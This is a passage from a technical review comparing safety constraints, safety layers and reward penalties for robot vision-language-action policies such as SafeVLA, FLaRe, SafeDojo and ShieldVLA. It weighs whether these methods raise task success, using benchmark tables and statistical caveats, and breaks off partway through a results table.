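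However, the comparison favors the new method. The figures for π0.5 and AEGIS match those in the first version of Hu and colleagues' paper, in which they locked the gripper's orientation. Their later version reports 54.3% for π0.5 alone on Long tasks. Against that baseline, the gain on Long would be about 22 points instead of 41. English and colleagues also take obstacle positions from the simulator, while AEGIS has to estimate them from images.

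The robot using constrained flow matching also seems to have had more time than the one using AEGIS. In Hu and colleagues' AEGIS tests, Long episodes end after 550 steps and all others after 300. On one Long task at Level II, episodes with constrained flow matching average 581 steps. Its success rate there was 70%, compared with 30% for AEGIS, but some of its successes may have come after step 550. A matched comparison would give all three policies the same step limit, freedom of movement and obstacle information.

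### When the constraint tells the robot what to do

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) presents a filter that accepts constraints as written instructions, such as "avoid the milk box". Geometric layers like AEGIS need a formula for the distance to an obstacle, whereas this filter learns to estimate whether an action will lead to a later violation even if the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. It is called a latent filter because it can work from a VLA model's internal representation of the scene instead of measured positions. When an action looks unsafe, the filter tries several alternatives and, among those it rates as safe, picks the one closest to the original.

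They tested it on 50 scenes per task, once with exact object positions and once with camera images:

| Task | No filter (%) | Filter with exact positions (%) | Filter with images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block, success | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Moving a block, episodes with a collision | 76 | 46 | 46 |
| Wiping a table, share of dirt removed | 62 | 9 | 6 |
| Wiping a table, episodes with a collision | 84 | 48 | 72 |
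| Stacking three blocks in order, success | 0 | 48 | 52 |

In the block-moving task, q is almost 0. Without the filter, the robot collided in 76% of episodes and succeeded in all of them, so no collision caused a failure. The filter could therefore only lower the success rate, which fell by 40 to 60 percentage points.

In the stacking task, success rises from zero to about half, but for a different reason. The constraint specifies which block the robot must grasp next. The original controller always reaches for the nearest block, and Tabbara and colleagues arranged the scenes so that the nearest block is never the right one at the start. The robot therefore can't succeed without the filter, which supplies the missing instruction. The result shows that the filter can follow written constraints, but the experiment doesn't test whether avoiding harm helps a robot that already has the instructions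 for its task.

### What a layer adds besides the constraint

A test with and without AEGIS measures the effect of everything the layer brings, including its depth cameras and extra neural networks.

Park and colleagues provide some evidence that the extra vision-language model is not essential. KNOWS identifies the target from the parts of the image that π0.5 attends to, and treats everything else as an obstacle. With fixed obstacles, it raised average success by 12.9 points, nearly as much as the 14.0 points from the AEGIS-style filter. KNOWS still needs depth images and a separate network that outlines the objects, so the test does not show how much the constraint could achieve without better perception.

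Better information alone doesn't guarantee a gain either. Zou and colleagues gave exact obstacle positions to both the barrier layer and their own method, VLA-Stem, a small policy that follows the VLA model's planned path and adjusts it around obstacles. On the cube task with fixed obstacles, the barrier layer reached 16.2% safe success and VLA-Stem 52.2%. But Zou and colleagues also trained VLA-Stem by reinforcement learning with a reward for completing the task. When the robot stowed objects in scenes without obstacles, VLA-Stem raised success from 61.4% to 70.6%. Avoiding obstacles can't explain that gain, and the extra task training is a more likely cause.

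The added parts can also introduce errors. If the vision-language model names the wrong object, AEGIS guards against the wrong one. *VLPSA* (2026) notes that a single ellipsoid around an object with a hollow shape takes up too much space, which can leave the arm with almost no permitted motion. These errors could hide a benefit of the constraint, just as better perception could exaggerate it.

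## Costs as training feedback and as regularization

A cost applied during training can change the policy itself, whereas a run-time layer corrects the actions of a finished policy. Training costs might raise task success in two main ways. They may work as feedback by showing the learner early which actions lead to failure. They may also work as regularization by steering training away from reckless behavior that succeeds in the training houses but fails elsewhere. In direct tests, fixed penalties left success unchanged or lowered it. SafeVLA's robustness results fit the regularization explanation in one test but not in another.

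### Feedback at each mistake

FLaRe's robot receives a reward only if it completes its task. The imitation-trained model that SafeVLA starts from completes only 14% of fetching tasks, so early in fine-tuning about six of every seven practice episodes bring no reward. If the robot drives into a dead end at step 60 and runs out of time at step 600, the missing reward doesn't show that step 60 was the mistake.

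The training settings add to the problem. PPO judges an action by whether things went better or worse afterwards than the critic had predicted. In both FLaRe and SafeVLA, a surprise that comes k steps after the action counts with a weight of

(0.99 × 0.95)^k

The weight given to a later outcome is about 0.74 after 5 steps, 0.05 after 50 and 0.002 after 100. A collision cost that arrives 5 steps after a bad turn therefore keeps about three-quarters of its weight. An unexpected failure 100 steps after an action has almost no direct effect on how the algorithm rates that action. Before such a failure can affect the rating much, the critic has to learn that certain positions tend to end badly, which takes many episodes.

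But costs only carry information about collisions, so they help the robot complete its task only if the actions that cause collisions also cause failures. If feedback were the main source of SafeVLA's gain, the gain should be largest on fetching, where rewards are rarest. The reported gain on fetching is 3.2 points, compared with 4.3 on object finding, but both figures are too uncertain to be conclusive.

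### How extra rewards can change the best policy

Reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide a learner, can backfire. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

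Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which extra rewards are safe to add. Let Φ be any function that gives each state s a number, called its potential. If the robot moves from s to s′, the extra reward must be

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. With extra rewards of this form, the best policies for the new reward are exactly the best policies for the old one. The reason is that the terms cancel along an episode. Over T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

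γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

and if the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s_0) is left. That amount depends on where the robot starts and not on what it does, so it cannot change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse: any other kind of extra reward can make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the task.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a version of the condition that is easy to check. Without discounting, the extra rewards must add up to zero around any loop that brings the robot back to the same state. Consider a robot facing a heavy cabinet, with a penalty of 0.5 per collision:

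- It drives 20 cm backward and 20 cm forward again. It is back where it started, and the extra rewards add up to 0.
- It tries to drive forward, hits the cabinet and stays where it is. It is again in the same state, but the extra rewards add up to −0.5.

The second loop breaks the condition, so the collision penalty is not potential-based. Discounting doesn't change this, because F depends only on the states before and after a step, while the penalty also depends on how the robot moved between them.

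A safety signal could be potential-based, with Φ as the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle, up to some maximum. The robot would then lose reward as it approached a cabinet and regain it on leaving. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, such rewards have the same effect as better initial estimates of future reward, so they give the learner a head start without changing its goal. Training SafeVLA's robot with a signal like this would show how much feedback alone can achieve. However, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful robot learning uses simpler extra rewards, which aren't guaranteed to leave the goal unchanged.

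### When standing still pays best

A collision penalty can make doing nothing the best policy. A robot that never moves has no successes and no collisions, so its total reward is 0. Suppose a moving robot succeeds with probability S and has c collisions per episode, each with a penalty p. Ignoring discounting, moving is better only if

S − p·c > 0

With a penalty of 0.5 per collision, a robot that completes every task but averages more than two collisions would get more reward by standing still. The risk that it learns to do so is greatest early in training, when it collides often and seldom succeeds. Once it stops moving, it has no more successes to teach it that moving can bring more reward.

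### Two tests of a fixed penalty

Hu and colleagues, who developed FLaRe, tested a collision penalty in 2024. They trained their finished fetching policy for about six more hours, subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each collision. Zhang and colleagues tested a different version, FLaRe-RS, as a baseline for SafeVLA. It starts from the imitation-trained model and subtracts all of SafeVLA's safety costs from the reward during fine-tuning. The table compares each version with FLaRe.

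| Penalty | Task | Task success, without → with penalty (%) | Collisions or cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per collision, after training | Fetching | 66.9 → 66.7 | 10.0 → 3.1 |
| FLaRe-RS | Object finding | 82.2 → 75.0 | 12.36 → 4.76 |
| FLaRe-RS | Picking up | 91.2 → 91.8 | 7.08 → 7.50 |
| FLaRe-RS | Fetching | 60.5 → 45.0 | 43.36 → 18.19 |

In the FLaRe test, the robot had over two-thirds fewer collisions but completed the same share of tasks. This counts against the idea that collisions were causing many of its failures, especially since the penalized policy also had extra training. The test could still have missed a moderate gain, because its margin of error is about 10 points either way if it had 172 episodes, like SafeVLA's fetching test. Because the penalty was added after the main training, the experiment also cannot show whether costs help a robot learn a task in the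 first place.

The robot kept attempting the task even though standing still would have given it a higher total reward. With a success reward of 1, its average total was 0.669 − 0.5 × 10.0 = −4.33 before the extra training and 0.667 − 0.5 × 3.1 = −0.88 afterwards, compared with 0 for a robot that never moves. It probably kept moving because it started with a competent policy, which six hours of small updates could not change much. Longer training might have taught it to stand still.

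FLaRe-RS had the penalty from the start of fine-tuning, and its average success rate was 7.4 points lower than FLaRe's. If the two sets of episodes are independent, the 95% interval for the pooled difference is about −12.5 to −2.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Most of the loss was on fetching, where success fell by 15.5 points. Fetching also has the rarest rewards and the highest costs. On picking up, the penalty changed neither success nor cost by much. If Zhang and colleagues used the same penalty for all three tasks, the penalty that lowered success at fetching was still too weak to make the robot safer at picking up.

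The two experiments differ in when the penalty began, which events it covered and probably how large it was, though SafeVLA's list of training settings does not give its size. Neither experiment supports the claim that penalizing unsafe behavior raises task success.

### What an adjustable multiplier changes

SafeVLA's Lagrange multiplier gives the robot less incentive to stand still than a fixed penalty does, because the weight on cost falls once the robot is within its budget. With a fixed penalty of 0.5, a robot that succeeds in 60% of episodes at an average cost of 2 has a total of 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, so it would do better by not moving. The same robot is already within SafeVLA's budget of 2.3. The multiplier therefore falls toward zero and the total approaches 0.6, so moving is clearly better, and the robot gains nothing by removing violations that the budget allows.

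The protection is incomplete, because while the robot is far over budget, the multiplier can grow large enough to make standing still the best choice for a time. If the robot stops, its cost drops to zero and the multiplier falls again, but the robot still has to rediscover the task from rare rewards.

Zhang and colleagues compared the adjustable multiplier with several fixed penalties. The fixed penalties that kept the cost within the limit all gave lower success rates than the adjustable multiplier. This is evidence that adjusting the multiplier is a better way to meet a given cost limit. It does not show that a limit raises success, because every policy compared was penalized for unsafe behavior. The adjustment method also matters, since SafeVLA's gain almost disappeared with the PID version.

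In an ideal problem, a fixed penalty equal to the multiplier's final value would favor the same policies as the budget. The benefit of adjusting the multiplier during training would then come from its effect on how training proceeds. The multiplier starts near zero, so the robot can collect successes before the penalty grows, and a later decrease lets the robot recover performance.

### Fewer ways to be reckless

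Regularization is any restriction during training that discourages solutions fitted too closely to the training data. A robot that practices in a fixed set of houses might learn that it can push between a certain kind of chair and table. In a new house, the same move could leave it stuck. A cost on collisions discourages such habits, so the robot may rely more on behavior that also works in new houses.

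Costs also shrink the range of behavior that the robot tries. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to search recorded episodes for kinds of unsafe behavior beyond their original five. One kind it found was movement without progress, such as spinning or rocking back and forth, which had an average cost of 5.36 per episode for FLaRe and 0.24 for SafeVLA. The constraint evidently suppressed this waste of time. The original five types already covered about 95% of these events, so the violation was not entirely new. SafeVLA's success on object finding was only 4.3 points higher, so most of this wasted movement probably did not cause FLaRe's failures.

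If the constraint improves generalization, SafeVLA's lead over FLaRe should grow when conditions differ from training. Two of the robustness tests report success for both:

| Test | FLaRe (%) | SafeVLA (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard object finding | 82.2 | 86.5 | 4.3 |
| Instructions with synonyms | 57.0 | 74.9 | 17.9 |
| New types of scene | 37 | 39 | 2 |

The gap with synonyms is the largest difference in task success between the two methods in the paper. If each policy ran 200 episodes, the 95% interval for this gap is about 9 to 27 points. It is 13.6 points larger than the standard gap, but that increase is less certain, with an interval of about 2 to 25 points.

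It is not obvious why a cost on collisions would help a robot understand different words. Unconstrained training may have overwritten more of what the starting model knew about language. A robot that misunderstands its instruction also wanders for longer, and FLaRe's cost in this test rose to 41.5 while SafeVLA's was 2.5. If wandering often leaves FLaRe stuck in a corner, SafeVLA may succeed more often because it is still free to move when it comes across the right object, which would not be an effect of regularization. The difference may also be luck, since the comparison involves one network of each kind.

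The test with new scene types is a better test of the regularization idea, because the layout and furniture change. Zhang and colleagues used DivScene, which has 81 scene types, including shops and hospitals. SafeVLA was far safer there, with an average cost of 1.0 against 10.5, but its lead in success was 2 points, smaller than in familiar kinds of homes. SafeVLA led by 9 points in stores and by 1 to 3 points in two of the other five scene groups, and tied in the other three. Both policies lost more than half of their success in the new scenes, so the constraint gave little or no protection against the change.

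The other robustness tests have success rates for SafeVLA but no matching ones for FLaRe, so they can't show whether an unconstrained policy's success would have fallen more or less. Changing colors, lighting and materials lowered SafeVLA's success by an average of 4.2 points on object finding, 1.5 on picking up and 2.5 on fetching. Its success fell to 29.6% with garbled instructions and to 19.5% with the word order changed.

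The variety of the training scenes had a much larger effect than the constraint. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same method for limiting cost but trained SafeVLA in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, success on object finding dropped from 86.5% to 64.5% and cost rose from 1.85 to 5.01.

### Telling regularization from other causes

Better feedback, regularization and fewer harmful collisions could all produce the same final success rate, but they predict different results elsewhere.

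Longer training would help show whether costs act as feedback or as regularization. The unconstrained policy should catch up if costs only speed up learning, but not if they prevent overfitting, because more training in the same houses gives it more chances to learn behavior that doesn't transfer. A larger gap in success between the two policies in new houses than in training houses would also point to regularization.

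Researchers could check for the effect of harmful collisions by training and testing both policies in a simulator where the robot slides along obstacles. The navigation experiments showed that contact rarely causes failure under these conditions, so preventing it should add little to task success. Any remaining gain would have to come from something else.

Another control would replace the safety cost with a restriction unrelated to safety, such as a penalty when the policy differs too much from the starting model. If success rose by the same amount, the robot would have benefited from restricted training in general, not safety in particular. Each of these tests needs several training runs per method. The published SafeVLA experiments include none of these tests.

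### Older experiments in which safety sped up learning

Safe reinforcement learning has a longer history with small networks and simpler robots, and some results show safety and task success rising together.

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained two policies, one for the task and one for getting out of danger:

1. Before practice begins, a network learns from recorded violations to estimate how likely an action is to lead to a violation.
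2. During practice, the task policy proposes each action. If the estimated risk is too high, the recovery policy acts instead.
3. The algorithm updates the task policy as if the robot had carried out the proposed action, so the policy learns what follows from proposing it. Without this step, the robot rarely completed its task.

The tests covered six simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. The method's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method, and about 3 times in a test on a surgical robot. This ratio can rise without any additional successes, since a robot with 100 successes and 10 violations scores about ten times as high as one with 100 successes and 100 violations.

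The counts of successes are more relevant. In one task, the robot had to lift a red block out of a group without toppling the others. The version of Recovery RL that plans with a learned model of the robot's movements succeeded more often than every other method, including unconstrained learning, and had the fewest violations. In five of the six tasks, Recovery RL succeeded more often than the next best method or about as often.

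Two features of the experiment favored this result. Every violation ended the episode and was therefore a failure, which corresponds to q = 1 in the two-route example. Recovery RL also learned from recorded violations (20,000 steps of data in the block task), which the unconstrained learner and a fixed-penalty baseline did not use. Performance dropped sharply when Thananjeyan and colleagues skipped the initial training on this data. Their result shows that knowing about dangers in advance can help a robot learn tasks in which accidents end the attempt, but not that the same limit would help without the data.

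*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) uses a control barrier function, as AEGIS does, but during training, so that the policy learns from the corrected actions. The next version of the policy therefore starts from safe behavior instead of needing the same correction again.

They added this method to two standard algorithms, TRPO and DDPG. In the first task, the learner balances a pendulum and must keep it within 1 radian of upright. With the barrier, both algorithms came close to the best possible reward very quickly and never left the safe region. Without it, they only sometimes found an equally good policy, and took longer to do so. The safety limit is almost the same as the goal in this task, since both keep the pendulum near upright, whereas a rule against touching furniture would give a robot much less information about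 where to find an apple.

In the second task, the learner drives the fourth of five cars in a line and tries to save fuel without getting too close to the others. TRPO learned faster with the barrier, although plain TRPO did as well in some runs. DDPG failed to learn a good policy with or without the barrier, so safe exploration was not enough. The barrier method also had an approximate model of the system's motion, which it improved during training. Cheng and colleagues credit this model for part of the faster learning, and the unconstrained learners had no such model. Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021) likewise report in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions* that a barrier layer guided exploration effectively, and their method also learns with a model.

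These experiments are consistent with the faster learning that Oh and colleagues saw in their simulated car. In each experiment, safety constraints helped when a violation ended the attempt or when the safety method added knowledge of the system.

### Benchmarks where constraints cost reward

On Safety Gym and its successors, constrained methods usually earn less reward than unconstrained ones. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested three algorithms on two Safety Gym tasks in which a simple robot drives to a goal among hazards. Each algorithm had ten training runs, with five evaluations per run. Unconstrained DDPG earned the most reward on both tasks but had low safety. Limiting the probability of a violation gave more reward and more safety than limiting cumulative cost. A comparison between two constrained methods can therefore show safety and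 reward rising together even when both methods earn less than the unconstrained learner.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) covers 40 navigation tasks and 6 speed-limit tasks for single robots. It reports each constrained algorithm's reward relative to that of ordinary PPO, which is unconstrained.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *CRAX*, the most recent large benchmark. They designed its eight tasks so that high reward usually brings more cost, and they treat the reward of ordinary PPO as a rough guide to what a learner can achieve when it ignores safety. They tested PPO and seven safe learning methods. Each method trained for 500 million steps with ten random seeds, which protects against lucky runs far better than SafeVLA's single scores do. No safe method was best across the tasks.

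This design limits what such benchmarks can show about household robots. Some of the benchmarks' hazards are regions that the robot can drive through at a cost, so a violation need not interrupt the task. Others are speed limits, and the robot may earn the reward by exceeding them. In terms of the two-route example, q is often close to zero, in which case a constraint can only remove useful options. The benchmarks also measure total reward, not the share of tasks completed. These results show that a constraint does not improve learning in general, but they don't rule out a gain in tasks where contact leaves the robot stuck.

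Some evidence also suggests that a strict limit slows learning. *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) gives the learner a much larger budget at first and shrinks the extra allowance to almost zero by the end. On four simulated tasks, this method earned at least about as much reward as the best of the other constrained methods, some of which did much worse than unconstrained TRPO. If early costs mainly provided useful feedback, relaxing the limit at the start should have hurt performance. SafeVLA's multiplier starts at 0.001, so its robot also trains with almost no penalty for costs at first, though for a shorter period.

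## Training budget, data and baselines

A gain in success can be attributed to the constraint only if the policies being compared were otherwise trained alike. SafeVLA's comparison with FLaRe comes fairly close to this, as do comparisons between two pairs of methods in *SafeDojo*. In all three, the constrained policy's average success rate was 2 to 3 percentage points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

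### Conditions that can raise success on their own

A matched comparison needs the same starting model, demonstrations, training scenes, number of practice steps, tuning effort, sensors and rule for choosing the final network. Results from Zhang and colleagues, Hu and colleagues and *SafeDojo* show how much most of these can matter:

| Condition | Comparison | Task success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | SPOC with two different vision networks, object finding | 43.0 and 58.4 |
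| Demonstrations | SPOC with its usual demonstrations or a larger set from a related benchmark, object finding | 58.4 and 38.0 |
| Training scenes | SafeVLA after practice in simple one-room scenes or in full houses, object finding | 64.5 and 86.5 |
| Practice steps | SPOC before and after FLaRe's 50 million steps, fetching | 14.0 and 66.9 |
| Tuning | SafeDojo with a poor or a good starting weight on cost, one task | 36.0 and 74.0 |
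| Sensors | SPOC without or with a box marking the target in the image, fetching | 14.0 and 59.7 |

Each of these differences is at least five times SafeVLA's average gain over FLaRe, and none comes from adding a constraint to a policy that lacked one. The box around the target raised fetching success by almost 46 points without any reinforcement learning, nearly as much as 50 million steps of reinforcement learning did. The version of SPOC trained on the larger set of demonstrations did worse than the version trained on the smaller set.

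Choosing the final network can also create an apparent gain. Suppose a developer saves ten networks during training, all with a true success rate of 85%, and tests each in 200 episodes. If the results are independent, the best of the ten will score about 89% on average. Comparing that score with a single unselected baseline whose true rate is also 85% will show a false gain of about 4 points on average. Choosing the network on one set of episodes and reporting its score on another avoids this.

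Tuning a baseline badly widens the gap between it and a new method, just as tuning the new method well does, and a misprint can be enough to cause bad tuning. Hu and colleagues list FLaRe's learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, as 0.0002. But they write elsewhere that they used a rate ten times smaller, and that 0.0002 made success at fetching collapse to zero. Anyone who copied the listed value could end up with a failed baseline, and almost any constrained method would then appear to raise success. Zhang and colleagues list the smaller value for SafeVLA and for their fixed-penalty baseline, so they seem to have avoided this mistake.

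### How well SafeVLA's comparison is matched

Zhang and colleagues divide their comparisons into fair and unfair ones, and count FLaRe as fair because it starts from the same imitation-trained model as SafeVLA and trains for "no fewer steps". SafeVLA trained for 15 million steps on object finding and on picking up, and for 25 million on fetching. Hu and colleagues' original FLaRe experiments used 20 million steps for object finding and 50 million for each of the other two tasks. Longer training therefore doesn't explain SafeVLA's advantage over FLaRe, whether Zhang and colleagues retrained FLaRe or used the original networks.

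That answer does not apply to SPOC, which learned only by imitation. SafeVLA appears to start from the SPOC version with the DINOv2 vision network, and it beats that version by an average of 33 points over the three tasks. FLaRe, which practiced without constraints, beats the same version by 30 points, about nine-tenths of SafeVLA's improvement.

Training scenes are a more serious concern. Zhang and colleagues describe the starting model and number of steps in the fair comparison, but not the houses in which FLaRe trained. SafeVLA trained in scenes that contain the benchmark's special hazards. When it trained in one-room scenes without them, its success rate on object finding was 64.5%, lower than FLaRe's 82.2%, even though the safety constraint was still in place.

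The one-room scenes differed from the full houses in more than their hazards, so the experiment does not show how much the hazards alone contributed. If FLaRe was trained in ordinary houses and SafeVLA in houses with hazards, familiarity with the test conditions could explain a gap of 3 points. This objection does not apply if both were trained in the same houses.

Tuning effort was not quite equal either, but there is little sign that this inflated the result. Zhang and colleagues tried three cost budgets and three ways of adjusting the multiplier, settings that an unconstrained method doesn't have. However, the augmented Lagrangian version and the looser budget both scored slightly higher than their main result.

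### FLaRe's published scores

FLaRe did better in its developers' own tests than in the SafeVLA comparison. If SafeVLA is measured against those published scores, its average gain disappears:

| Task | FLaRe, published (%) | FLaRe in the SafeVLA comparison (%) | SafeVLA (%) | SafeVLA minus published FLaRe (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object finding | 85.0 | 82.2 | 86.5 | +1.5 |
| Picking up | 91.8 | 91.2 | 92.8 | +1.0 |
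| Fetching | 66.9 | 60.5 | 63.7 | −3.2 |
| Average | 81.2 | 78.0 | 81.0 | −0.2 |

This would be strong evidence against the gain if the two groups had used the same test. Hu and colleagues used CHORES, while Zhang and colleagues used Safety-CHORES, which is based on it. The benchmarks share the same simulator, robot cameras, set of 20 actions and limit of 600 steps, and both test in houses the policy has not seen. The published FLaRe rates are also consistent with 200, 171 and 172 episodes, the numbers Zhang and colleagues list, so the two benchmarks may share many of their test tasks. The main known difference is the hazards Zhang and colleagues build into their scenes.

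Other policies that appear in both papers give a rough idea of how much harder Safety-CHORES is. SPOC's success rate on object finding is 55.0% in the FLaRe paper and 43.0% in the SafeVLA paper. PoliFormer, a navigation policy trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, drops from 85.5% to 80.4%. Both drops are larger than FLaRe's 2.8 points, so FLaRe's lower score on this task is probably due to harder scenes rather than a poor reproduction of the method.

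The fetching results are less clear. FLaRe loses 6.4 points, while SPOC scores 14.0% in both papers, but SPOC's success rate is so low that it had little room to fall. FLaRe's loss could also be chance, since two tests of 172 episodes each can easily differ by 10 points at these success rates. SPOC is an imperfect basis for comparison, too, because Hu and colleagues used a slightly modified version of it.

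The published scores therefore don't refute SafeVLA's gain, and the fetching result should not count as evidence that the constraint reduced success. But a 3-point gain is fragile, because FLaRe's own average changed by 3.3 points between the two papers. Running SafeVLA and the original FLaRe networks on the same CHORES episodes would separate the effect of the benchmark from any difference between the policies.

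### How SafeDojo compares methods

*SafeDojo* is better designed to isolate the effect of the constraint, because all seven policies start from the same network, a version of the VLA model OpenVLA-OFT. The five trained with reinforcement learning get the same number of updates. They are trained only on Level I of SafeLIBERO, where the obstacle is near the target, so Level II tests them on obstacle positions that were not in their training.

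The new method in the paper trains the arm inside a video model that predicts what the camera would show after each action:

1. From one starting image, the policy proposes 16 different sequences of actions, and the video model predicts the result of each, eight actions at a time.
2. One network rates each predicted image for task success. Another estimates the chance that each action touches the obstacle.
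3. The cost of a sequence is the average of its 16 highest contact estimates, so a short dangerous moment is not diluted by a long safe one.
4. The algorithm compares the reward and cost of each sequence with the average of its group. It then subtracts the cost comparison, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, from the reward comparison.

The paper compares this method with the starting model, AEGIS, reward-only PPO, SafeVLA's method and two unconstrained methods that also practice inside video models, WMPO and WoVR. Each cell shows task success in percent at Level I / Level II:

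| Policy | Spatial | Goal | Object | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.5 / 57.0 | 83.5 / 62.0 | 50.5 / 63.0 | 45.0 / 26.5 | 52.12 / 52.12 |
| AEGIS | 27.5 / 36.0 | 57.0 / 47.5 | 32.0 / 37.0 | 13.0 / 12.0 | 32.38 / 33.13 |
| PPO | 35.0 / 57.5 | 84.0 / 64.5 | 48.5 / 62.0 | 49.0 / 24.5 | 54.12 / 52.12 |
| SafeVLA | 41.0 / 68.5 | 83.5 / 67.5 | 54.5 / 67.0 | 38.0 / 23.0 | 54.25 / 56.50 |
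| WMPO | 54.0 / 72.0 | 85.5 / 64.5 | 63.5 / 59.5 | 39.5 / 27.0 | 60.62 / 55.75 |
| WoVR | 53.5 / 66.0 | 77.0 / 62.5 | 29.0 / 51.0 | 43.0 / 21.0 | 50.62 / 50.12 |
| SafeDojo | 59.5 / 74.5 | 80.0 / 64.0 | 73.5 / 60.0 | 45.0 / 29.5 | 64.50 / 57.00 |

### SafeVLA against reward-only PPO

PPO and SafeVLA are the most closely matched pair, since both train in the simulator and SafeVLA adds a cost budget to PPO. If the test used 800 episodes per level, SafeVLA completed one more task than PPO at Level I and 35 more at Level II. Over both levels, its success rate was 2.25 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of about −1.2 to +5.7 if the two sets of episodes are independent.

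The average difference is small, but individual suites show larger differences in both directions. SafeVLA scored 5 to 11 points higher than PPO on the Spatial and Object suites at both levels. On the Long suite, it scored 11 points lower at Level I and 1.5 points lower at Level II.

Results from one of the Long tasks, putting soup and cream cheese in a basket, suggest why a constraint can lower success. At Level I, PPO hit the obstacle in 76% of episodes but still completed the task in 72%, so many collisions did not prevent success. SafeVLA hit the obstacle in 54% of episodes but completed the task in 56%. In another Long task, with two mugs, PPO avoided the obstacle in 86% of episodes and SafeVLA in 94%, but success fell from 54% with PPO to 36% with SafeVLA.

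The step limits on the Long suite also appear to have differed. AEGIS's episodes average exactly 500 steps on two tasks it never completed, so its limit was evidently 500. SafeVLA averages 584 steps on one of those tasks, and PPO's longest average is 532. The shorter limit may have lowered AEGIS's score, but more time cannot explain why SafeVLA completed fewer Long tasks than PPO.

The same pattern appears on a physical arm, in 50 trials per policy over five tasks. SafeVLA completed 40% of trials and PPO 36%, a difference of two trials. Safe success was 36% for SafeVLA and 14% for PPO, so the constraint greatly increased safe completions but had little effect on total completions.

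### SafeDojo against WMPO

WMPO is the closest unconstrained counterpart to SafeDojo. Both methods train inside a video model, with a separate network for each task. SafeDojo's success rate is 3.9 points higher than WMPO's at Level I and 1.25 points higher at Level II. The combined gain is about 2.6 points, with an interval of −0.8 to +6.0.

SafeDojo and WMPO are less well matched than SafeVLA and PPO, because WMPO is another group's method and may differ from SafeDojo in much more than the constraint. Such differences can have a large effect. WoVR also trains inside a video model without a constraint, but its success at Level I is 10 points below WMPO's and slightly below the starting model's. One reason may be that WoVR trains one network for each suite of four tasks instead of one per task. With WoVR as the unconstrained baseline, SafeDojo's gain at Level I would have been almost 14 points.

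SafeDojo's 10-point lead over SafeVLA at Level I does not show whether constraints help, because both policies have one. The two methods also learned from different data. SafeDojo's networks learned from 1,500 recorded episodes per suite, half with collisions, while SafeVLA learned from its own attempts, which included 4,282 unsafe episodes on the Spatial suite.

*SafeDojo* also compares its full method with a version that used unconstrained training, on a single Spatial task at Level I. The full version completed 60% of episodes and the unconstrained version completed 40%. *SafeDojo* attributes the difference to unsafe shortcuts, which can block the arm's motion, loosen its grip or move the target. This comparison is the paper's most direct support for the claim that a constraint raises success, and the claim is plausible for tasks with an obstacle next to the target. But if each version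 ran 50 episodes, as in the main test, the difference is only ten episodes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 39 percentage points.

Tuning had an even larger effect on the same task. The multiplier's starting value matters a great deal because training lasts only 20 to 100 updates. Success was 46% with a starting value of 0.1, 74% with 0.2, 60% with 0.3 and 36% with 0.6, so a poorly tuned constrained version can do worse than the unconstrained one. A version with the multiplier fixed at 0.3 succeeded 68% of the time, more often than the adjustable version that started at 0.3.

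The developers then used 0.2 for the main results, where the score for this task is again 74%. They had chosen the setting using one of the test tasks, which may have slightly inflated their method's results. If the task had scored 60%, as it did with the 0.3 setting, the Level I average would be about 0.9 points lower, a drop equal to nearly a quarter of SafeDojo's lead over WMPO. The paper reports no similar search for the other methods.

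### How ShieldVLA switches between reward and recovery

SafeVLA balances safety against task reward at every step, even when the robot is far from any hazard. Tayal and Nambi argue that this makes the policy too cautious. In ShieldVLA, a separate network called a safety critic determines whether the safety goal or the task goal applies.

The critic works with a safety margin ℓ, which is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it is violating the safety condition. For an observation o and action a, it estimates the worst margin the robot will meet later, even if it acts as safely as possible afterwards:

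Q(o, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ + γ min(ℓ, Q_next)

Here Q_next is the critic's estimate for the best next action, and γ is a discount factor. Suppose the current margin is 0.4, but the best next estimate is −0.2 because the robot is moving too fast to stop. With γ = 0.99, the critic's estimate is 0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × (−0.2) = −0.194. Because this estimate is negative, the critic flags the action as unsafe while the current margin is still positive.

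Training then compares Q with a small threshold δ:

- If Q is above δ, the update uses only the task reward, as in ordinary PPO.
- If Q is at or below δ, the update ignores the reward and changes the policy's action in the direction that raises Q.

The margin comes from a vision-language model that answers short questions about each camera image, such as how close the nearest obstacle is. Tayal and Nambi calibrate the answers against a record of which episodes contained a violation. After training, the robot doesn't need the critic or the vision-language model.

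### What ShieldVLA's gain consists of

ShieldVLA's reported improvement over SafeVLA is 0.13, or 13 percentage points, on average over five simulated tasks. Tayal and Nambi call this a gain in task success, but they count only episodes without a violation, so the figures are safe success rates:

| Task | "Unconstrained" (%) | SafeVLA (%) | ShieldVLA with collision signal only (%) | ShieldVLA (%) |
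|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a simple simulated car | 8 | 22 | not tested | 32 |
| Wheeled robot, navigation | 30 | 34 | 31 | 54 |
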